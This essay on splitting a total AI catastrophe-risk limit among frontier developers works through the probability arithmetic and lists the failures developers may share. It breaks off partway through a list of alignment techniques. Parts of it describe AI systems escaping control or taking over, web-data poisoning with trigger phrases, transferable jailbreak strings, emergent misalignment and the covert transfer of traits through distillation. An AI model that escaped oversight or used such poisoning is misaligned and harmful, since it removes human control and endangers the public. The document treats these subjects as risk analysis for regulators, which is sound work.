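# Why Separate Risk Limits for AI Developers May Not Add Up to a Safe Total

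## What it means to divide a catastrophic risk limit among AI developers

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. Governments worry about a few kinds of catastrophe from these models: terrorists could build a biological weapon with a model's help, attackers could use one to knock out critical infrastructure, or an AI system could escape human control and do large-scale harm on its own. Any one of the companies could bring about such an event, and the public wants to avoid it whichever company is responsible. But regulators license, inspect and fine companies individually. An obvious way to turn the public's concern into a rule for each company is to limit the total risk from all of them and then divide that limit among them.

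An authority sets a *total risk limit*, which is the highest probability it will accept of an AI catastrophe from all developers combined in a stated period. It then allots each developer a part of that limit, called a *risk share*. As a running example, suppose the total risk limit is 1% a year and five developers each have a share of 0.2%. The shares add up to 1%, so it seems the authority can check each developer against its own share without considering the other four.

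The 1% is illustrative. It isn't especially strict, since a 1% risk every year for ten years gives a cumulative risk of a little under 10%. The shares don't have to be equal, and an authority could give a larger share to a developer that offers larger benefits. This form of limit has a precedent in the AI literature. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts established risk management to AI, prefers to express a company's risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. In the running example, the definition of "catastrophe" fixes the severity, so only the probability has to be divided.

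### How other industries divide their targets

Aviation has divided risk this way for decades. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems caused roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, so the industry set an objective of less than one for all systems together. It then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective by 100 gives each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that US regulators use the same figure. The total depends on the assumed number of conditions. An aircraft with 300, each exactly on target, would have a total of up to three accidents per 10 million hours.

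American regulators did the opposite for rocket launches. To simplify licensing, they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old sum of 90. In British nuclear regulation, Koessler and colleagues report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits alone don't cap the total risk for the country, because each new plant gets its own allowance.

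AI differs from these cases because no one oversees all the ways that five competing companies could cause a catastrophe. An aircraft manufacturer oversees all the failure conditions in its own design, so it can look for a single fault that would trigger two of them.

### The case for and against risk thresholds

A limit must exist before anyone can divide it, and in 2024 it was an open question whether AI should have numerical risk limits at all. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published an early full analysis of the question. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, in terms of likelihood and severity. They contrast it with a capability threshold, which is a model ability that calls for extra safety measures, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. They also contrast it with a compute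 threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training.

Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they directly address the risk society cares about, while capability and computation are only proxies for it. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for cyberattacks and pandemics, which helps a company allocate its safety effort consistently. Fixing the number in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, after the assessment, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can still choose its own safeguards (measures that lower a model's risk, such as training, monitoring, access limits and security), so the regulator doesn't lock in methods that may soon be out of date.

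Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the chief objection to risk thresholds. Past incidents supply little data, so assessors rely on models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A threshold rewards a company for estimating low, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate hard to challenge. Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

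They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates, in their view, should inform decisions but not determine them. They thought regulators had the best claim to set the risk thresholds, and that these thresholds could be given more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

Koessler and colleagues mostly considered a single company deciding whether to train or release a model, but two of their points apply to dividing a limit among developers. First, a limit should be stricter the fewer risk scenarios it covers, because it then covers a smaller part of the overall risk. By the same reasoning, an authority with a 1% limit for the industry would set a 0.2% limit for each of five developers. Second, they found it unclear whether *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline,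 should be measured against a baseline that includes competitors' systems. They warned that if the baseline includes the systems competitors are expected to build, each company might behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. In the running example, each of the five developers could report adding less than 0.2% to a danger that the other four would create anyway. All five would then meet their limits, but the total risk could still be well above 1%.

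### The AI Futures Project's cap on each company

The closest thing to a per-developer limit in recent policy debate is the last of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which this forecasting group published in August 2026. The other three are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that companies may use only older models to automate their own AI research. The fourth limits risk directly. Its authors think it the best regime in principle and also the hardest to run well. (They describe all four as tentative, the product of about a week's work.)

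The government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them the same access to a company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The company's figure would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company. The government would then require the company to stay below a threshold, such as the proposal's example that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

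The cap therefore applies to each company. The proposal sets no separate limit for the industry and only forecasts the total risk. As an example, it supposes that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that the regime could lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. By its calculation, this means an average of roughly 1% per month with three frontier companies.

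Those numbers are consistent if the 1% limit applies to each company separately. If the three companies' failures are independent and each company's monthly risk stays at 1%, the chance of getting through a month without a takeover is 0.99³, or about 97%, and the accumulated risk reaches 40% after 17 months. (If the 1% covered all three companies together, it would take more than four years to reach 40%.) If a fourth company joins under the same cap, the risk over 17 months rises to about 50%, and with five companies it is 57%, even though every company complies. As with the British nuclear limits, each new entrant gets a new allowance. Under a limit on total risk, the existing companies' shares would have to shrink when a new one joined.

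One percent a month is about 11% a year for a single company, more than fifty times the 0.2% share in the running example. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold enormously high by aviation's standards, but argues that even it may be very hard to meet when the technology is changing so fast. The actual monthly maximum would be higher than 1%, because the group expects less risk early on and more later.

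They acknowledge the scheme's weaknesses. It needs competent assessors who produce accurate numbers, and companies will pressure those assessors. Because the result rests on judgment, a hostile government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. They also concede that short-term assessments of one company don't easily account for its effects on others, such as when competitors steal its model or distil it (train their own model on its outputs). This limitation matters especially for dividing risk among companies.

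### What governments and companies use instead

As of December 2026, no government appears to have set a total limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no developer appears to have accepted a numerical share of such a limit. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) finds that the frameworks in which twelve companies describe how they manage severe risks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

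Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and all scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Some companies do specify severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Neither makes clear what probability of such an event it would tolerate. This gap still drew criticism in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

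Companies use an if-then rule about capabilities. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds in sequence. A model that crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without further safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and checks whether the model meets a second threshold for acceptable deployment or further training. Neither step requires anyone to write down a probability, so there are no probabilities to add across companies.

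Anthropic comes closer than most developers to producing the information needed to set its share of a total risk limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months with an overall assessment of the risk from its models, and Anthropic (2026) describes these reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy relies on capability thresholds and arguments for safety, and sets no numerical cap on risk. Anthropic says it dropped an earlier promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did because the overall risk depends on many developers, and if one pauses alone, the least careful may set the pace. That is an argument for a common limit, though Anthropic has an interest in not pausing.

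Legislation has so far focused mostly on disclosure and process. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. A 0.2% risk limit written into a developer's framework might therefore be enforceable, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August on federal arrangements for frontier models whose rules the government had not made public, so outsiders cannot check whether those rules include a numerical risk limit.

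Any scheme of shares would involve few parties. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six US companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All except Nvidia, which is chiefly a chipmaker, are the main American frontier developers. The AI Futures Project counts only three companies at the frontier in its example, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. With so few companies, an authority could assess each one in depth, but it could not count on errors averaging out, as an insurer can with a million drivers.

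### From one developer's figure to the total

A *stand-alone estimate* is the probability of catastrophe that an assessor reaches by examining one developer alone, taking its rivals' actions and the industry's shared assumptions as given. Both the Risk Reports and the AI Futures Project's company-by-company assessments are naturally read as stand-alone estimates. In the running example, the authority collects five such estimates, finds each at or below 0.2%, and concludes that the total is at or below 1%, which can be wrong for more than one reason.

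Suppose all five developers rely on the same training method, and the method has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If one developer's system failed, that would be a reason to expect trouble at the others. This is called *dependence*, meaning that learning of one developer's failure changes the probability of another's. Dependence alone does not push the total above 1%, as long as each developer's true probability of failure stays at 0.2%. The hidden flaw is dangerous because it makes all five estimates too low at once.

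*Interaction* occurs when one developer's conduct changes the probability that another causes a catastrophe. For example, if one developer releases a model early, a rival might cut its own testing short to keep up, raising the rival's risk from, say, 0.2% to 0.5%. The rival's risk assessment would then be out of date, even though it was sound when the assessors signed it.

An authority that wants to rely on shares should therefore first settle what it is adding and when the sum is a ceiling on the total risk. It should then examine the causes of failure that developers have in common, how often their models fail together in practice, and how such failures affect the total. After that, it should consider racing, where a developer moves faster or does less safety work for fear of falling behind, and whether companies lower their safeguards when rivals do. Some of the risk may belong to no single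 developer, and someone has to be responsible for it before the authority can choose a form of limit that would hold.

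## Checking whether separate risk figures add up to the total

Before an authority adds five figures of 0.2%, it has to decide what they measure. In the running example, the total risk limit applies to the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year. That chance can't exceed the sum of the developers' figures, so keeping the sum within the limit is enough. An authority might instead care about the expected loss, which is exactly the sum of the developers' expected losses, however their failures are related. If it cares about the chance that several developers fail together, the usual method is to multiply their separate chances, and the product can be wrong by a factor of billions. If it cares about the chance that total losses exceed some size, the sum of the developers' figures can be too low even when every figure is correct.

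### Expected losses

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 0.2% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people is an expected loss of two deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each way of attacking, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm expected without AI and adds up the results. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring a single deployed AI system, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and splits it among the system's datasets, hardware and models.

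To see why expected losses add, imagine 100,000 equally likely versions of next year, each written as a row in a table. Each of the five developers has a column, which records how many deaths that developer causes in each version. The expected total is the average of the row totals. It comes out the same whether one adds along the rows first or down the columns first, so

E(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₅) = E(L₁) + E(L₂) + … + E(L₅),

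where L₁ is the first developer's loss and E means the expected value. It makes no difference whether the developers' bad years fall in the same rows. Five developers with two expected deaths each have ten between them.

The total loss must equal the sum of the columns. If two catastrophes would have killed the same person, someone must decide which column to count that death in. If two catastrophes make each other worse, someone must also assign the extra deaths to a column. Banerjee and Raju make these assignments by convention. They call their split an operational allocation, deny that it implies causal independence, and include any interaction between components in the components' own figures. The figures therefore add up by construction, but an assessor couldn't necessarily find a component's figure by examining that component alone. An assessor who sees only one company would have the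 same difficulty.

An authority may also object that expected loss ignores how deaths are distributed. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) illustrates this with two people, one with a 1/2 chance of dying and the other with a 1/4 chance, in a world with eight equally likely states. The expected number of deaths is three-quarters in all three of the following cases, but the distribution differs. If the risks are independent, both people die in one state, exactly one dies in four, and nobody dies in three. If the second person dies only when the first does, both die in two states, exactly one dies in two, and nobody dies in four. If they never die together, exactly one dies in six states and nobody dies in two.

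Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation always means a higher chance of simultaneous deaths. It also makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, by which they mean more spread out around the same average. But the chance that *anyone* dies goes the other way. It is 6/8 when the two never die together, 5/8 when the risks are independent, and 4/8 when the deaths coincide as often as possible. So an authority that wants as few disastrous years as possible should prefer correlated failures, and one that fears several disasters at once should prefer the opposite. (Bernard and colleagues note that it isn't obvious society should be averse to bunched deaths in the first place.)

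Expected loss also requires an estimate of severity, and a few extreme outcomes can dominate the total. A 0.2% chance of human extinction amounts to about 16 million expected deaths. If an authority capped each developer at two expected deaths a year, that would limit the developer's extinction risk to roughly one in four billion a year. Data on severity is poor even for familiar harms. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculation on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

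### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Start with two developers, A and B, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year. In the 100,000 versions of the year, A causes one in 200 versions and B in 200. Suppose both do so in k of those versions. Adding 200 and 200 counts these k versions twice, so the number of versions with at least one catastrophe is 400 − k. In terms of probabilities,

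P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

This is the inclusion-exclusion formula. The overlap k can range from 0 to 200, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 0.2% and 0.4%.

For more developers, the formula subtracts the probability of each pair failing together, adds back each group of three, and continues with alternating signs. With five developers it has 31 terms, and an authority would know only the first five, which are the individual probabilities. Fortunately it can do without the rest. Consider any version of the year in which m developers cause a catastrophe. It contributes m to the sum of the developers' counts but only one to the number of disastrous years. Since m is at least one in every disastrous year, the sum can't be smaller than the number of disastrous years. This gives Boole's inequality:

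P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅,

where p₁ is the first developer's probability, p₂ the second's, and so on. The inequality doesn't require independence or any other assumption about how the failures are related. The gap between the two sides is the expected number of additional catastrophes, meaning those beyond the first in a year.

Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, gave the full range of possible values, now known as the Fréchet bounds. For n developers they are

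max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper limit in the first line is Boole's inequality, capped at 1 because no probability can exceed 1. The lower limit holds because "at least one fails" includes every case in which the riskiest developer fails. In the second line, the upper limit holds because the developers can't all fail together more often than the safest one fails. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, explains that these bounds are the best possible without information about how the failures are related. The range can't be narrowed without that information because each limit is the true answer for some pattern of dependence.

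For five developers at 0.2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore between 0.2% and 1%. It is 1% if no two developers ever cause a catastrophe in the same year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.998⁵, which leaves a 0.996% chance of at least one catastrophe. If all five always fail in the same years, the chance is only 0.2%.

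| Five developers, each with a 0.2% chance per year | Never in the same year | Independent | Always in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one causes a catastrophe | 1.0% | 0.996% | 0.2% |
| Two or more do | 0 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| All five do | 0 | 3.2 in 10¹⁴ | 0.2% |
| Expected number of developers that do | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The difference between 1.0% and 0.996% is tiny compared with the error in any estimate of AI risk. Ferson and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing for rare failures in general. One event has a probability between 0.15% and 0.25%, and another between 0.025% and 0.035%. The upper limit on the chance that at least one happens is about 0.285% under every assumption they consider except perfect dependence, where it is 0.25%. The answer depends mostly on the uncertainty in the individual probabilities.

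If assessors give ranges, an authority should add the upper ends. Suppose they estimate that each of the five developers poses a risk between 0.1% and 0.4%. The total could then be as high as 2%, so the authority can't conclude that the industry is within its 1% limit, even if their best guess for each developer is 0.2%.

Knowing that the dependence is positive barely lowers the ceiling. Ferson and colleagues show that if two events can only be positively dependent, the upper limit on "at least one" is the figure for independent events. For the five developers, that would bring the ceiling down from 1% to 0.996%. (With more than two developers, "positively dependent" has to mean something fairly strong here: learning that some of them got through the year safely must never raise the probability that another one fails.)

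The sum is a looser upper bound on the total risk when the probabilities are large or the period is long. In the AI Futures Project's example of three companies, each with a 1% risk per month for 17 months, adding the monthly figures gives 51%, while the total risk is about 40% if the failures are independent. Over a long enough period the sum passes 100% and becomes useless, though it never understates the risk. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the sum is exact if each developer's figure is the chance that it alone causes the extinction, because no two of these events can both happen.

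### The chance that developers fail together

An authority may also have reason to care about joint failure. It might hope that if one company's AI system escapes control, other companies' systems will help contain it. That plan fails if those systems become dangerous at the same time.

If the five developers' failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.002⁵, or 3.2 in 10¹⁴, which is about once in 31 trillion years. If the failures always coincide, the chance is 0.2%, or once in 500 years. That is more than 60 billion times as high, even though each developer's own risk is the same in both cases.

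Dependence doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect to matter. Bernard and colleagues give the formula for two risks with correlation ρ:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two developers each have a 0.2% chance of failing and their failures are uncorrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.0004%. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 0.0204%, roughly fifty times as much. The same correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from just under 0.40% to 0.38%, so an authority that tracked only that figure would see a slight improvement.

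Checking the developers in pairs isn't enough either. Bernard and colleagues point out that pairwise correlations don't fully describe how more than two risks depend on each other. Suppose an authority established that every pair of the five developers was independent, so that any pair fails together with a probability of 4 in a million. It could still be that whenever two of them fail, all five do. The chance that all five fail would then also be 4 in a million, 125 million times the figure for full independence.

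The chance that both A and B fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. Anterola and colleagues use this method for the stages of a cyberattack. They define each stage's probability on the condition that the earlier stages succeeded, so the product doesn't rely on independence (although they acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages). For AI developers, the conditional probability could be anything from zero to one, and an assessor who examines only A or only B can't determine it. If there is a 50% chance that B fails in a year when A does, the chance that both fail is 0.1%, which is 250 times the figure for independence.

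Engineers have long known that multiplying failure probabilities can give badly wrong answers. Ferson and colleagues note that components often come from the same vendor, share a repair history or are in the same building during a fire. They report that in engineering practice, failures from such common causes can often dominate random hardware failures. They count the idea that analysts can ignore dependence among the field's most pernicious myths. Ignoring positive dependence is safe when estimating the chance of at least one rare failure, because it overestimates that chance, but it is dangerous when estimating the chance of joint failure, which it underestimates.

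### Losses above a given size

Many regulators limit deaths with a curve rather than a single number. They might accept accidents that kill ten or more people at one frequency, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more at a much lower one. Koessler and colleagues found that, at least for fatalities, thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common in regulation than thresholds with one pair, such as an expected value. If an authority applied such a curve to the AI industry's total losses, it couldn't safely divide the curve among developers by giving each a share of the probability.

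Suppose each of the five developers' catastrophes would kill exactly 1,000 people, and the authority wants to limit the chance of more than 1,500 deaths from AI in a year. No developer could cause that many deaths alone, so each truthfully reports a probability of zero, and the sum is zero. But there is a 0.2% chance each year that all five failures coincide and kill 5,000 people. The sum therefore isn't an upper limit on the total risk, even though all five figures are correct.

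The definition of "catastrophe" therefore matters. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law counts property damage from a single incident rather than adding it up over a year. If each such incident involves only one developer's system, Boole's inequality applies. Under an annual total, five unrelated incidents from different developers, each causing $300 million in damage, would together count as a catastrophe that no developer's separate figure covered.

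An authority that wants to limit annual losses can still divide the limit among developers, but it has to divide the size of the loss too. If total deaths exceed 5,000, at least one of the five developers must have caused more than 1,000. So the chance of more than 5,000 deaths is at most the sum of each developer's chance of causing more than 1,000. This holds however the developers' risks are related, but it requires each developer to meet a much stricter test.

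Alternatively, the authority could limit expected losses. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a loss of at least a given size can't exceed the expected loss divided by that size. With ten expected deaths a year, the chance of 5,000 or more is at most 0.2%. That is also the chance when all five failures coincide, so in this example the inequality allows for the worst possible dependence between them. The authority would still have to estimate severity, which is difficult.

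### Why the sum is a good default

If the five developers' true probabilities are fixed and positively dependent failures are possible, the sum of those probabilities overestimates the chance of at least one catastrophe, and their product far underestimates the chance of joint failure. The authority in the running example wants to limit the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each developer's true probability is at most 0.2%, that chance is at most 1%, whether or not the companies use the same methods, hire from the same universities or buy chips from the same supplier.

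An authority can add AI developers' risk figures even if the risks are correlated, contrary to a common objection to separate limits. When the figures are simply added, correlation only creates a margin of safety. It would be a problem if the authority multiplied the figures or subtracted something from the sum to account for overlapping failures.

This helps in practice because the authority doesn't have to estimate dependence, which is hard when there have been no catastrophes to learn from. Assessors can examine one company without seeing its rivals' secrets. The five shares can be unequal, as long as they sum to 1%. If the authority later discovers that two companies share a weakness, it doesn't have to change their shares, provided each company's risk figure already fully accounted for that weakness.

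However, these shares may be stricter than necessary. If all five developers' failures always coincided, each developer could run a 1% risk and the total would still be 1%. Holding each to 0.2% would then leave four-fifths of the limit unused, and might considerably delay medicines or reduce economic growth. But relaxing the shares for this reason would be risky. If the authority allowed each developer 1% and the failures turned out to be independent, the total would be 4.9%. If the failures did coincide, all five developers would fail at once. So unless someone has very good evidence about how the failures depend on each other, and a plan for simultaneous failures, the authority should keep the shares adding up to the total limit.

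### How the ceiling can fail

Boole's inequality applies here only if all five probabilities describe the same world and every catastrophe is attributed to at least one of the five developers. Stand-alone estimates may not meet either condition.

The assessors' figures may rest on a shared assumption, such as the absence of a hidden flaw in a common training method. Each assessor's 0.2% is then the risk if the assumption holds, and the sum is a ceiling on the total risk only in that case. Boole's inequality would still hold for the true probabilities, but the authority wouldn't know them.

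The probabilities may also change with rivals' conduct, for example if one developer's early release leads another to cut its testing short. The five numbers the authority added could then be impossible to reconcile, because they can't all be true in the same year. Anterola and colleagues document that the companies recognize they depend on each other. Google DeepMind, for instance, acknowledges that its safety framework would effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. OpenAI considers other companies' behavior through the concept of marginal risk, so its assessment of a model could change when a rival's product changes.

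Finally, some harms need more than one developer's system. An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness in a power grid and another company's model to write the code that exploits it, when neither model could do both. Each assessor could correctly conclude that the model they assessed isn't capable of the attack, and the risk of a blackout would then be missing from all five figures. Banerjee and Raju's framework allows extra terms for interactions among AI systems. An authority could add such a term to its total, but it would then have to decide which developer's share to deduct it from.

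## Listing what frontier developers share

The sum of five stand-alone estimates is no longer a ceiling if all five rest on the same false assumption. An authority can look for such assumptions by listing what the developers have in common and checking, for each item, whether every assessor took it to be sound. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on AI in British finance, points out that individual firms can't see a shared dependency on their own. An assessor who examines only one developer has the same problem, so the authority would have to collect the information for the list itself.

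### Root causes and coupling factors

Nuclear engineers already have a method for this. They separate the *root cause*, the basic reason a component failed, from the *coupling factor*, whatever exposes several components to the same cause. Suppose two emergency pumps fail because moisture has corroded their switches. Moisture is the root cause, and the damp room they share is the coupling factor. The operator can seal the switches, or move one pump to a dry room so that moisture can't disable both.

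NUREG/CR-5485, an American guide to common-cause failures, sets out this approach. A later report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still sorts equipment into the guide's "common cause component groups". Members of a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and analysts think they have a high potential to fail together.

These headings carry over to AI fairly well. The "manufacturers" are the suppliers of chips, data and pretrained models. "Maintenance" is how developers train and update their systems, "environment" is the users and attackers those systems face, and "mission" is the work they do, such as writing code. An authority can list coupling factors without knowing of any flaw. For instance, human raters may tend to reward confident answers that are wrong in some dangerous way. Even if nobody has noticed this, the authority can still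 ask which developers train on human ratings.

Grouping too broadly is also a problem. The NRC report warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling could lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. It also says guidance needs revising for failures that affect more than one reactor unit, the nuclear problem most similar to failures shared by several AI developers. So for each item, the authority should also record how the developers differ.

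### Architecture and web data

The leading language models are all transformers, a type of neural network. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a handful of models with overlapping training data and similar architecture will have the same blind spots. It cites an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025.

A weakness of this kind can appear at several developers without any contact between them. If an odd string of characters made transformers ignore their safety training, an attacker who found it on one model could try it on the other four. Bengio and colleagues add that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share vulnerabilities. But developers use different model sizes, internal layouts and training recipes, and they keep most of the details secret. Knowing only that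 developers share an architecture doesn't help an authority much, because this is true of all of them and doesn't point to a particular flaw.

Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites. An attacker could plant pages that make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger phrase, and every developer that collected those pages might train on them.

Ordinary text could also give different developers' models a shared weakness. Researchers found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite later work that traces the effect to internal features linked to "evil" personas, which models acquire in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, mostly on huge amounts of text). If the same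 web text gives every developer's model these features, careless fine-tuning at any of the companies could trigger the effect.

Developers filter their data differently. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats. Two developers that start with the same web pages could end up with quite different risks. However, companies disclose little about their training data, so an authority would need the power to demand their records.

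### Training on rivals' outputs

Developers also acquire shared flaws by training on each other's outputs. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A flaw in one company's new model could therefore start entering a rival's training data within a day.

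DeepSeek's exchanges included grading tasks, in which Claude scored answers and the scores could serve as training rewards. If Claude, as a shared grader, overrates some kind of harmful answer, a DeepSeek model trained on its scores and any model Anthropic trains on its judgments could both learn to give such answers.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue for export controls on chips, so it isn't a neutral source, but other evidence also indicates that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual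 examples for training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

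Distillation can transfer only selected skills from a leading model. Anthropic also thinks that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, the distilled model would be more dangerous than the original, and an authority could infer little about its risk from a low risk estimate for the original.

### How far hidden traits spread

A trait that could spread through data showing no sign of it would be especially worrying, because no filter would catch it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found an effect like this, called *subliminal learning*. In their experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest.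 The student often came to prefer owls too.

But Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to have the same *base*, meaning the pretrained model from which later training starts. Most later experiments with number data agree:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.
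- Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A student from the Llama family did so in a few percent, up from zero.

The same pattern appears with skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was very good at counting letters, and the students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from about 27% accuracy to about 60% in the most successful version. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

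Preferences do sometimes pass from teacher to student when their architectures differ, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and looked for students with a stronger preference than every control student. In the Pythia family, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher passed this test, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

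Tang and colleagues also tried a richer form of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). With this method, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A developer can get full probabilities from its own models or from open-weight ones, which anyone can download, but a rival's closed service usually provides only text.

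Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another, even after researchers filter out direct mentions of it. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, which passed on a fondness for Catholicism, and found that about one row in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence", so the filter had probably missed some visible hints. Since rival developers mostly distil from ordinary text and code, this route may matter more to them than number lists.

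An authority should therefore record which developers build on the same base model. Five developers that each pretrain their own models have some protection against picking up hidden traits from each other's outputs, though not against plain errors in them. A company that builds on another's open-weight model has less protection, though the training method also matters. Feng and colleagues found that a student model with the same base as its teacher named cats 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, but 87% of the time when they used a cheaper method that makes only very restricted changes. Most of this research concerns animal preferences in models far smaller than frontier ones, so it's weak evidence about how a dangerous trait would spread.

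### Seven alignment techniques and how they fail

Developers also share methods for making models safe. Dung and Mai examined seven such techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** rewards a model for outputs that people prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** replaces or supplements the human judges with an AI that applies written principles.
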